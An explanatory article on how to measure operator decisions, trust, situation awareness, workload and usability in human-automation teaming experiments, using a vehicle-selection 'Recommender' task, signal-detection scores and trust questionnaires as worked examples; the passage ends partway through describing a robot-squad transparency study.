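# Measuring Trust, Situation Awareness, Workload and Usability Alongside Task Performance in Human-Automation Teaming Experiments

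## The experiments and what they measure

In human-automation teaming, a person and an automated system share work. The system recommends something or acts by itself, and the person supervises it or decides whether to follow it. Air traffic controllers work this way with software that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft, and armed forces use similar aids to manage uncrewed vehicles. Such systems are usually right, but the person does not always know when they are wrong. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

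Researchers study the same problem on a small scale in the laboratory. A volunteer plays the operator, who supervises the system or decides whether to follow its advice. The system, called the agent, is typically a program whose mistakes the researchers have planned in advance, so for every decision they know whether the operator should have agreed with the agent. They score the operator's decisions, and most also ask the operator to rate how much they trusted the agent, how hard the work felt, and how usable the system was. A few test how well the operator understood the situation.

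### A mission in the uninhabited vehicle task

A group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of these experiments on one task, which it developed with advice from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The operator picks the better of two uninhabited vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail, to send to a search area. The agent, called the Recommender, recommends one vehicle as Plan A, and the other becomes Plan B. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) set the Recommender to be right on 80% of 150 missions and told operators it was highly reliable but not perfect.

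In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) illustrate the task with a mission that requires a choice between a ground vehicle and an aerial one. A map shows each vehicle's route to the search area and gives numbers for its time to destination, discoverability (how easily outsiders could discover it) and fuel consumption. Lower is better on all three. A separate window shows how much each capability counts, which in this example is 20% for time, 40% for discoverability and 40% for fuel. The correct choice is the vehicle that is better on the capabilities with the larger combined weight.

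The operator must first correct the capability numbers. Four hazard symbols on the map stand for environmental factors such as thunderstorms, each with a letter for the capability it affects and a number for the size of the effect. Only factors on a vehicle's route count. Three do in this mission, and one adds 14 minutes to the aerial vehicle's journey. After the corrections, the ground vehicle is better on time and fuel (weightings 20 + 40 = 60) and the aerial vehicle is better on discoverability (weighting 40), so the ground vehicle is the right answer and the Recommender offers it as Plan A. Other missions are easier. With weightings of 80, 10 and 10, the operator only has to compare the vehicles on the capability weighted 80.

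The Recommender goes wrong by missing a relevant factor, getting its size wrong, or both. Suppose it counts the 14-minute delay as 10, so the aerial vehicle looks four minutes quicker than it is. If the ground vehicle's true lead is ten minutes, the advice is still right. If the true lead is three minutes, the aerial vehicle appears faster, scores 20 + 40 = 60, and wrongly becomes Plan A. Gegoff and colleagues call mistakes that leave the advice correct inconsequential and those that make it wrong consequential. Tatasciore and colleagues included inconsequential mistakes in 10% of the missions with correct advice, to discourage operators from choosing Plan B whenever they noticed an error.

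After each mission, the operator learns whether the Recommender's advice and their own choice were correct. The operators, mostly students, first practise on 20 missions without the agent and can earn a small bonus for good decisions. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that such novices differ from experts in motivation, skill and cognitive ability.

The agent is also less capable than its description suggests. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), it was right on 75% of missions, while operators had averaged 82 to 84% in unaided practice. Someone who accepted every recommendation would probably have done worse than someone who ignored them all. A real aid would presumably have to be more accurate to be worth buying, but the low accuracy is useful in an experiment because operators who agree blindly get lower scores.

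The details vary between experiments. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, even removed the recommendation in half of the missions, leaving operators with only the rest of the display.

| Experiment | Operators | Missions each | Agent's reliability | Time limit | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | 120 | 65% or 90% | 60 s | Medium or high transparency; reliability |
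| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 | 200 | 75% | 25 s | Low or high transparency; whether the agent gave its confidence |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2025 | 142 | 120 | 82.5% | 60 s | Amount of explanatory information; recommendation or none |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025 | 73, then 88 | 150 | 80% | 24 s, then 30 s | Low, high or operator-chosen transparency; in the first experiment also the cost of a wrong decision |

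Reliability is defined differently in the 2023 experiment than in the other three. In the 2023 experiment, a mission counted as unreliable whenever the agent's information was inaccurate, even if Plan A was the right vehicle. In the others, the reliability percentage refers only to the recommendation.

### Misuse and disuse

An operator misuses the Recommender by accepting wrong advice, for example by sending the aerial vehicle because the Recommender undercounted its delay. Disuse is rejecting correct advice, such as turning down the ground vehicle when it is the better choice.

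The terms "misuse" and "disuse" are older than the task and once had a wider sense. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean a general overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" to mean neglect of the automation, commonly after too many false alarms. The narrow sense is easier to count, but under it an operator who has stopped checking altogether commits no misuse as long as the agent happens to be right.

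*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adds a case that cannot occur in the vehicle task, in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong suggestion but then makes a wrong correction. The vehicle task has only two options, so if Plan A is wrong, Plan B must be right. Outside the laboratory there are often many alternatives, so an operator who is good at rejecting bad advice in the experiment may not find the right option in practice.

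### What the operator can see of the agent

Most of these experiments vary transparency, which is how much the interface shows of the agent's aims, reasoning and expected results. Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the model that many experimenters use as a guide, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. It has three levels:

1. What the agent is doing and trying to do: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
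2. Why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
3. What it expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty about both.

An interface does not need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may do well enough with the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning. Bhaskara (2017) noted in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* that nobody had yet tested this.

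In the vehicle task, the low-transparency display is a table with larger rows for the capabilities that carry more weight. High transparency adds labels for the better and the poorer vehicle on each capability, and a bar graph of the agent's calculation. The graph has a symbol for each factor the agent counted and shows how much that factor added or subtracted. An operator can catch the undercounted delay by comparing the 14 on the map with the 10 above the bar. If the agent missed the factor entirely, its symbol is absent from the graph. Medium transparency gives only the final scores, so the operator has to redo the sum to find the mistake.

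Other laboratories use the same transparency terms for different things. In the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, high transparency added predicted outcomes in some, the agent's uncertainty in another, and the age of the report behind the agent's advice in another. Even within the vehicle task, Tatasciore and colleagues in 2024 treated the agent's stated confidence as separate from transparency, though they acknowledged that it overlaps with level 3. Readers should check the pictures of the screens before comparing averages from two papers on "high transparency".

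### Trust, situation awareness, workload and usability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the agent's advice. An operator may trust an agent and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Calibration is the match between trust and what the agent can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little to disuse, so a higher trust rating is not always better. Chen and colleagues point out that showing people more about an unreliable agent ought to lower their trust in it. The harm at stake in the vehicle task is the loss of part of a bonus, at most 30 Australian dollars in the 2025 experiments, which is much less serious than what pilots and ships' crews face.

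Situation awareness is, roughly, knowing what is going on. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. Bhaskara gives the example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, understands their purpose from their grouping and position, and foresees an attack. Chen and colleagues modelled their transparency levels on Endsley's, and the two are easy to confuse. Transparency levels describe the information on the screen, which the operator may not take in, whereas Endsley's levels describe what the operator is aware of.

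Workload is the demand a task makes on the operator's limited mental capacity. Experimenters usually measure it by asking operators to rate it. Transparency could raise or lower workload, since a fuller display gives the operator more to read but may also leave less to calculate. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, but thought that projections calculated by the agent could offset part of the rise.

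Usability is how easy and satisfactory a system is to use. In these studies it is nearly always a score from a questionnaire with statements such as "I think that I would like to use the Recommender frequently". Operators in the 2023 experiment rated the system as more usable when the agent was more reliable, so the score depends on more than the screen.

One reason to record these measures is to explain a result. If decisions improve with higher transparency, operators may have understood the situation better, or they may have had less to work out, and researchers cannot tell which from the decision scores alone. Bhaskara found that only one of the five studies had measured situation awareness, and urged researchers to measure it directly, along with operators' understanding of the agent. Researchers have not fully adopted this advice. Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment covered nearly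 everything else, but they note that it did not measure situation awareness.

Ratings can also point to problems that the task did not expose. Vehicle missions arrive one at a time, with feedback after each, so an operator who chooses well but reports being close to the limit of what they can handle might fail if given a second task at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this concern, citing earlier work in which transparency did not protect accuracy from competing tasks or severe time pressure. But a high workload rating is only a hint, and adding the second task to the experiment would be a better test.

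People may also choose not to use the system at all. A student in the laboratory has to work with the Recommender for the whole session, whereas the paper-mill operators could reject their controllers. Lee and See conclude that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, although trust does not completely determine reliance.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2008 that situation awareness, workload and trust help researchers understand and predict how people perform with complex systems. They were replying to critics who said these were folk concepts that no evidence could refute. Researchers can check the claim in each experiment by testing whether a rating predicts anything that the decision scores do not.

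### Primary and secondary outcomes

With this many measures, some will probably favour a new design and others will not. Researchers can guard against picking the favourable ones by choosing a primary outcome before they see the data. The main claim rests on this one result. Every other planned measure is a secondary outcome, used to explain, qualify or add to the primary result. Any type of measure can be primary or secondary. Decision time is often secondary even though it is not a questionnaire measure, and an experiment on a warning display could properly make situation awareness its primary outcome.

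Many papers in this field do not rank their outcomes. In both of their papers, Gegoff and colleagues list accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability side by side. Tatasciore and colleagues came closer in 2025, when they calculated how many operators they needed to detect an effect on the accuracy of automation use, which shows that they planned around that outcome. But accuracy in their paper covers four measures: how often operators accept correct advice, how often they reject wrong advice, how well they tell the two apart, and how strongly they lean towards agreeing. In the first experiment, higher transparency raised the acceptance of correct advice but did not change the ability to tell good advice from bad. The researchers reported no benefit because they went by the ability to tell the two apart, but they would have reported one if they had gone by acceptance of correct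 advice. When a paper does not rank its outcomes, readers have to do so themselves, ideally before they look at the results.

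## Choosing the primary outcome and scoring the operator's decisions

Experimenters can choose a primary outcome by starting from the decision that someone will make with the result. Suppose a defence force has to pick one of two displays for an agent it already owns, and knows roughly how often the agent is right. It wants the display that leads operators to choose the right vehicle more often, so it should compare overall accuracy. Another team may want to know whether a display helps operators catch the agent's mistakes, perhaps because nobody knows yet how many the agent will make in service. That team needs to measure how often operators catch those mistakes, because overall accuracy can rise while operators catch fewer of them.

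The experimenters then write down one measure and one comparison before they collect data. "Accuracy of automation use" is too vague, since it can mean any of four things. "The difference in d′ between the high- and low-transparency displays, over all missions, with a missed deadline counted as a wrong choice" leaves them much less freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. A correction for multiple tests limits the false positives that come from trying several measures, but it does not identify which result the claim was supposed to rest on.

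The choice of primary outcome also affects the sample size. For their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues used their earlier work to set the expected difference between displays at 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d = .43). Cohen's d is a general measure of effect size and is unrelated to d′. They calculated that 73 operators, each using both displays, would give them a 95% chance of detecting this difference. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as large would have required about 280 operators. In the first experiment, hit rate rose by exactly .43 standard deviations, so the experiment found the expected effect if the calculation was for hit rate, but not if it was for sensitivity.

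### What each measure rewards

Experimenters can compare candidate primary outcomes by asking how an operator could score well on each without good judgement. An operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate, and one who rejects everything has a perfect correct rejection rate, so neither rate works as a primary outcome unless the experimenters also report the other. Overall accuracy is harder to inflate, but when the agent is usually right, operators can raise it just by agreeing more.

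Decision time has a similar weakness, because the quickest strategy is to accept the advice without reading it. Tatasciore and colleagues average decision time over only the missions the operator got right. This removes some careless answers, but in a task with two options, half of blind guesses are right and stay in the average. Also, if one display lets operators solve harder missions than another, the two displays are timed on different missions.

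Time makes most sense as a primary outcome when a late decision is useless, or when the experimenters expect equal accuracy and want to know which design leads to faster decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who received a plain recommendation from an AI took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who received only evidence to explore took 48.5 seconds and were not significantly more accurate.

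### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse decisions under uncertainty, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Here the two things are correct and wrong advice. A hit is accepting correct advice, and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice, so the false alarm rate is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The two scores are:

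d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations, so .50 becomes 0, .84 becomes about 1 and .16 becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means operators accept wrong advice as often as correct advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice.

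Take an invented experiment with two displays and an agent that is right 80% of the time.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .88 | .95 |
| Correct rejection rate | .60 | .45 |
| False alarm rate | .40 | .55 |
| Accuracy with this agent (80% reliable) | 82.4% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.46 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy if the agent were 60% reliable | 76.8% | 75.0% |
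| Accuracy if the agent were 90% reliable | 85.2% | 90.0% |

Accuracy for display A is .80 × .88 + .20 × .60 = .824, and its d′ is 1.175 − (−0.253), or 1.43. Display B's accuracy is 2.6 points higher, but its d′ is almost the same and its bias towards agreeing is nearly twice as large. B's operators are barely better at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy is higher mainly because they accept more of both, and most of what they accept from this agent is good.

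That can still be a good reason to buy display B. Over 100 missions, its operators reject 5.6 fewer correct recommendations than A's and accept 3 more incorrect ones. B is better if the two errors are equally harmful, but A is better if accepting an incorrect recommendation does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. An experimenter who knows how much harm each error does can use a primary outcome that scores each decision by its payoff.

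The ranking also depends on the agent's reliability. The two displays are equally accurate when reliability is .15/.22, or about 68%, and below that A is more accurate. This assumes that operators would accept correct advice and reject wrong advice at the same rates with a less reliable agent, which they may not. In the 2023 vehicle experiment, Gegoff and colleagues found that operators with medium transparency accepted correct advice less often when the agent was less reliable. With high transparency, their hit rate held steady, but they caught fewer of the more reliable agent's errors. The 68% figure is therefore a warning that the ranking can reverse, and finding the actual point would require an experiment at the lower reliability.

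Real displays have produced much the same pattern. In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues found that high transparency raised the hit rate, d′ and the bias towards agreeing, but left correct rejections unchanged. In 2025, the team pooled six experiments on the vehicle task and again found that sensitivity rose because operators accepted more correct advice, while they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. That is disappointing for anyone who wants transparency to protect against the agent's errors, even though d′ went up.

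A negative c is not a fault in itself. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) worked out how bias affects accuracy when the person's own first answer differs from the agent's. A neutral bias is best when the two are about equally accurate, and leaning towards the agent improves accuracy when the agent is better. In one dataset on spotting fake hotel reviews, the agent was right 87% of the time and people 51%, barely above chance. Those people could have been much more accurate if they had accepted more advice, without getting any better at judging it.

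Small differences in d′ also call for caution. The formulas assume that correct and wrong advice produce two bell curves of equal width in the operator's mind, and one hit rate and one false alarm rate per operator are not enough to check this. When bias shifts as much as it does between displays A and B, a d′ difference of 0.09 could easily come from that assumption being wrong.

Readers also need to know what an author counts as the signal, because the interpretation of c depends on it. Benk and Miller counted a hit when a participant detected a theme that was present, whether or not the AI had recommended that answer. Their main measures were d′, which did not differ significantly between groups, and c, which was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that received recommendations than in the group without AI. A lower c in their study means that participants needed less evidence to say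 a theme was present, whereas in the vehicle task it would mean that participants agreed with the agent more.

### Perfect scores and scarce errors

An operator who accepts every correct recommendation has a hit rate of 1, and z of 1 is infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of missions used to calculate the rate. Another correction adds 0.5 to every count and 1 to every number of trials, even when the rate is not 0 or 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, used this second correction. Experimenters should choose a correction in advance, because the choice changes the scores.

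When the agent is usually right, either correction can give a positive d′ to an operator who does not distinguish good advice from bad. The 2025 experiments had 50 missions per display, 40 with correct advice and 10 with wrong advice. An operator who accepts all 50 without looking has a true d′ of 0. The first correction turns the hit rate into 39.5/40 and the false alarm rate into 9.5/10, which gives a d′ of 0.60. The second correction gives 0.56. If one display leads more operators to accept everything, part of its average d′ will be an artefact of the correction, so it is worth reporting how many operators had rates of 0 or 1 under each display.

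Ten wrong recommendations are also too few to measure one operator precisely, because each decision moves the correct rejection rate by ten percentage points. Accepting five wrong recommendations instead of four lowers an operator's d′ by 0.25, nearly three times the difference between displays A and B. Averaging over many operators reduces this noise, but a study with correct rejections as its primary outcome needs to plan for it. More missions would help, though these sessions already lasted two and a half hours. Making the agent wrong more often would also help, but it could change how operators treat the agent.

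### Operator alone, agent alone and both together

An operator who accepts every recommendation unread scores 80%, so Display B's 85% is a gain of only 5 points, and Display A's gain is 2.4 points. With a 90% reliable agent, accepting everything would score 90%. At the same acceptance rates as before, operators would score exactly 90% with B and 85.2% with A, so they would add nothing to accuracy with B and would reduce it with A.

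Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general rule for operators who cannot tell correct advice from wrong. If they accept a share A of the advice and the agent's accuracy is R, their expected accuracy is A × R + (1 − A) × (1 − R). For any agent better than chance, this never exceeds R. For example, an operator who accepts a random 80% of the recommendations of an 80% reliable agent has an expected accuracy of 68%. Even operators who reject all the wrong advice cannot beat the agent if they accept less than 2R − 1 of its advice, which is 60% here, because they also reject too much correct advice.

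The operator's unaided score matters just as much. If the operators in the invented experiment could score 82% alone, which is roughly what operators scored during practice before the 2024 vehicle experiment, display A and its agent would together add 0.4 points.

The unaided score also shows a limit of d′, which in a task like this one measures skill at the task along with skill at judging the agent. Suppose an operator who is right 82% of the time ignores the agent completely, and the agent's mistakes fall on missions that are no harder than the rest. This operator will "accept" 82% of the correct advice and "reject" 82% of the wrong advice, for a d′ of 1.83, which is higher than the d′ for either display.

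An unaided baseline is easy to get wrong. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested an automated aid for recognising targets. Operators were 70% correct in the first unaided block and 84% in the second, against 81% and 82% in the two aided blocks. The aid seems to add at least 11 points compared with the first unaided block, but to do slight harm compared with the second. Practice probably explains most of the difference between the two unaided blocks. Twenty practice missions before the main session are therefore a weak baseline. It is better to measure unaided performance after the same amount of experience, or in a separate group, as Benk and Miller did.

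The team should at least outperform the better of the operator alone and the agent alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds an upper limit, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the agent's answer, and always follows the answer with the higher expected score. If this ideal score is 92% in the vehicle task, and operators alone score 82% and the agent alone 80%, the team can gain at most ten percentage points over operators alone. It gains 0.4 points with display A and 3 with display B.

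Guo and colleagues also split the shortfall into two parts. They calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to accept the agent's answer as often as the real operators did. The drop from the unconstrained ideal to that level comes from relying on the agent too much or too little, and the rest of the shortfall comes from relying on it in the wrong cases. More training on the agent's overall accuracy might correct the first problem but would probably do little for the second.

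A person and an agent can also work together without the person seeing the agent's advice. Berger and colleagues compared showing the advice with an arrangement in which a person and the agent answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. Using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, they calculated that this arrangement would be more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 points overall. It adds labour, because 22 to 49% of cases need the second person. An experiment that only compares a new display with an old one therefore can't show whether a display is the best way to use the agent.

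### Answers before and after the advice

Researchers who study AI advice usually call the behaviour they want "appropriate reliance", which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Hit rate and correct rejection rate measure this directly. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these rates do not distinguish an operator who was persuaded by correct advice from one who already had the same answer.

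Their solution is to ask for an answer before the advice and another one after it. They set aside every case in which the first answer matches the advice, since nobody can tell there whether the operator relied on the agent or on themselves. Two measures remain:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the operator switches to the advice, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
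- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the operator keeps the first answer, out of those where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Other studies also use looser counts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement fraction (how often the final answer matches the advice), the switch fraction (how often operators adopt the advice after initially disagreeing with it), and accuracy in only the cases where the operator initially disagreed.

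A hypothetical operator shows how much these measures can differ. Over 100 two-option missions, the agent is right on 80 and the operator's first answer is right on 75. Both are right on 60 missions and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 35, and the agent is right on 20 of those. The operator switches to the agent's answer on 12 of those 20 and on 6 of the 15 where the agent is wrong, and never changes an answer that the agent agrees with.

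| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | (60 + 12 + 9) / 100 | 81% |
| Hit rate | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| Correct rejection rate | 9 / 20 | 45% |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 / 15 | 60% |
| Agreement fraction | 83 / 100 | 83% |
| Switch fraction | 18 / 35 | 51% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 21 / 35 | 60% |

Over all 100 missions, this operator has a d′ of 1.16 and a c of −0.70, a strong bias towards agreeing. Over the 35 disagreements alone, d′ is 0.51 and c is exactly 0. Both sets of numbers are correct, but comparing a c from the vehicle task with one from a study of disagreements would be badly misleading. Berger and colleagues count only disagreements. In their data, people adopted correct opposing advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong opposing advice in 80%, which gives a c of about +0.63. These people leaned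 towards rejecting advice, whereas operators in the vehicle task lean towards accepting it, but some of that difference comes from which cases are counted.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why the two relative measures should be reported together. They asked 200 people to sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from an agent that was right on half of the selected reviews. Highlighting the words behind the advice raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, with a borderline p-value of .05. The drop in relative self-reliance, from 71.9% to 69.5%, was not significant.

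Without highlighting, people switched to correct advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two and mostly stuck with their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% of cases in which people didn't switch to wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. With highlighting, people switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. This wider gap is better evidence of discrimination than either figure alone.

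A gain on one measure can come with a loss on another, and a single combined score can hide this trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, however, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. That difference is too small to count as a loss, but there is no sign that explanations helped anyone catch an error.

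Schoeffer and colleagues warn that operators asked for a first answer may anchor on it and defend it, and that in many real jobs nobody commits to an answer before seeing the advice. Asking for a first answer may therefore explain some of the operators' reluctance to change their answers in Schemmer's and Berger's data. Where operators will see advice from the start, as in the vehicle task, experimenters can show it from the start, score hits and correct rejections, and measure unaided skill on separate missions.

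### What the 2026 review found

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI through behaviour. Twenty of them recorded participants' answers before showing the AI's advice, at least in part. Twenty of the 22 also collected ratings such as trust or confidence, though Raees and Papangelis caution that ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

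The studies did not agree on what appropriate reliance is. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final answer. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took a dominance view, which asks whether the agent's influence did good or harm. The same sequence of answers can get a different label under each:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
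|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

An operator who rightly takes good advice is doing what the designers hoped for, but under the dominance view this still counts as beneficial over-reliance.

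Papers could also report over-reliance as 17% or 55% for the same operator, depending on the formula they use. The invented operator accepted 11 of the agent's 20 wrong recommendations, which is 55% over-reliance under the traditional view. The appropriateness view excludes the 5 missions where the operator had made the same mistake unprompted, leaving 6 of 15, or 40%. The formula in the review's appendix divides those 6 by all 35 disagreements, which gives 17%.

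"Appropriate" can also describe reliance over a whole experiment. Schemmer and colleagues use the term only when the operator and agent together outperform each of them alone. The invented operator passes this test by one point, but the participants in their own study failed it. Guo and colleagues find the case-by-case definition contradictory. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the agent alone, the person seems to have relied on the agent too little. Yet in some such studies, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the agent too much under the case-by-case definition.

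Final accuracy was the most common measure, in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. If a study reports over-reliance alone, any design that makes people reject more advice will look better, even if some of the advice they reject is correct. Raees and Papangelis want the field to settle on standard measures. Until it does, experimenters who collect first answers can publish the count for each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, so that readers can calculate the measure they prefer. Those who do not collect first answers can publish how many times people accepted and rejected correct advice, and the same for wrong advice.

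## Measuring trust and checking it against behaviour

An operator who accepts the Recommender's advice may trust it, may have worked out the same answer alone, or may have run out of time to check. The recorded decision is the same in each case, so experimenters also ask operators what they think of the agent. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with a questionnaire.

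A questionnaire and a record of decisions measure different things. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain the difference with a model from research on organisations. In this model, a person starts with a general propensity to trust, judges how trustworthy the other party is, and forms an attitude of trust. Reliance comes afterwards, when the person takes a risk by acting on that attitude. Many trust questionnaires mix these stages. People who rate a statement that the system is deceptive are judging the system, whereas people who rate "I trust the Recommender" are reporting the attitude itself.

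### The main questionnaires

By far the most common questionnaire is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. The operator rates each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable".

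Expert reviewers for a George Mason University database of human-robot interaction scales point out that Jian and colleagues' original paper does not explain how a collection of words about trust became the checklist's 12 statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. They also say that Jian and colleagues used a non-standard method to decide how many factors the checklist measures. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original checklist skews answers towards positive ratings. This skew is a limited problem when experimenters compare two displays, because it affects both, but a bigger one when they conclude from an average above the midpoint that operators "trusted the agent".

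Most importantly, the checklist responds to the agent's reliability. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an experiment with 75 people, both reliability and people's general propensity to trust predicted checklist scores at the end. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the checklist in two studies across a range of AI applications and validated a three-item short form. The short form suits an experimenter who wants to ask about trust several times in a session, but three items leave little room for measuring distrust separately.

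The vehicle experiments use a six-item scale adapted from Merritt (2011), with ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Defence researchers can also use the nine-item Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Porter and Fealing (2022) describe in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* as covering two elements, understanding and performance. These are worth looking at separately because an operator who knows exactly how a poor agent fails should score high on understanding and low on performance, and a single average would make that look like moderate trust.

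| Questionnaire | Items | What it covers | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian checklist | 12, rated 1–7 | Trust (7 items) and distrust (5 items) | Scores rise with reliability, but Gutzwiller and colleagues found a positive skew |
| Short form of the checklist | 3 | Trust | Validation by McGrath and colleagues |
| Scale in the vehicle experiments | 6, rated 1–5 | Trust | Scores rise with reliability, but Gegoff and colleagues report no separate validation of their wording |
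| Trust of Automated Systems Test | 9 | Understanding and performance | Porter and Fealing present it as a validated scale |

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter validated trust questionnaires, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which focuses on the Jian checklist, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Some change is hard to avoid, since operators need to know which system they are rating. But people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, and an average from 11 items on one scale is not comparable with an average from 12 on another. Experimenters should at least publish the items as the operators saw them.

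### One score or two

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, because people who gave high ratings for one tended to give low ratings for the other. Researchers who accept this reverse-score the five distrust items and average all 12. Others calculate separate averages for trust and distrust.

Scharowski and colleagues compared the two approaches in a preregistered online experiment. The 1,485 participants observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated what they saw. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted their ratings acceptably, while a single-factor model fitted poorly. An earlier validation by Spain and colleagues had found the same two factors for automation.

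A single score can hide large differences between operators. Reversing a distrust item turns a rating of x into 8 − x, so an operator who answers 4 to everything gets an overall score of 4. So does an operator who averages 2 on the trust items and 1.2 on the distrust items, and one who averages 6 and 6.8. The second operator has hardly any opinion of the agent. The third either has strong mixed feelings or ticked high numbers without reading the statements.

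It is less clear that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Some theorists argue that they are, because distrust comes with strong emotions such as fear while trust is calmer. But the checklist's trust items are all positive statements and its distrust items are all negative. People tend to answer similarly worded items in similar ways, and this alone can produce two factors. The distrust items also come first, so order could contribute. Reporting both averages is sensible either way, but an experimenter who wants trust as a primary outcome has to choose one of them, or the combined score, in advance.

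### Three trust surveys in one experiment

Trust questionnaires do not always measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found two constructs when they analysed existing trust scales together. An experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory shows how this can affect a result.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked 45 students, in three groups of 15, to monitor a simulated robot vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. The first group saw only the vehicle's current status, such as its battery level. The second also saw the hazards and advantages in the surrounding terrain, which explained why the status changed. The third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty.

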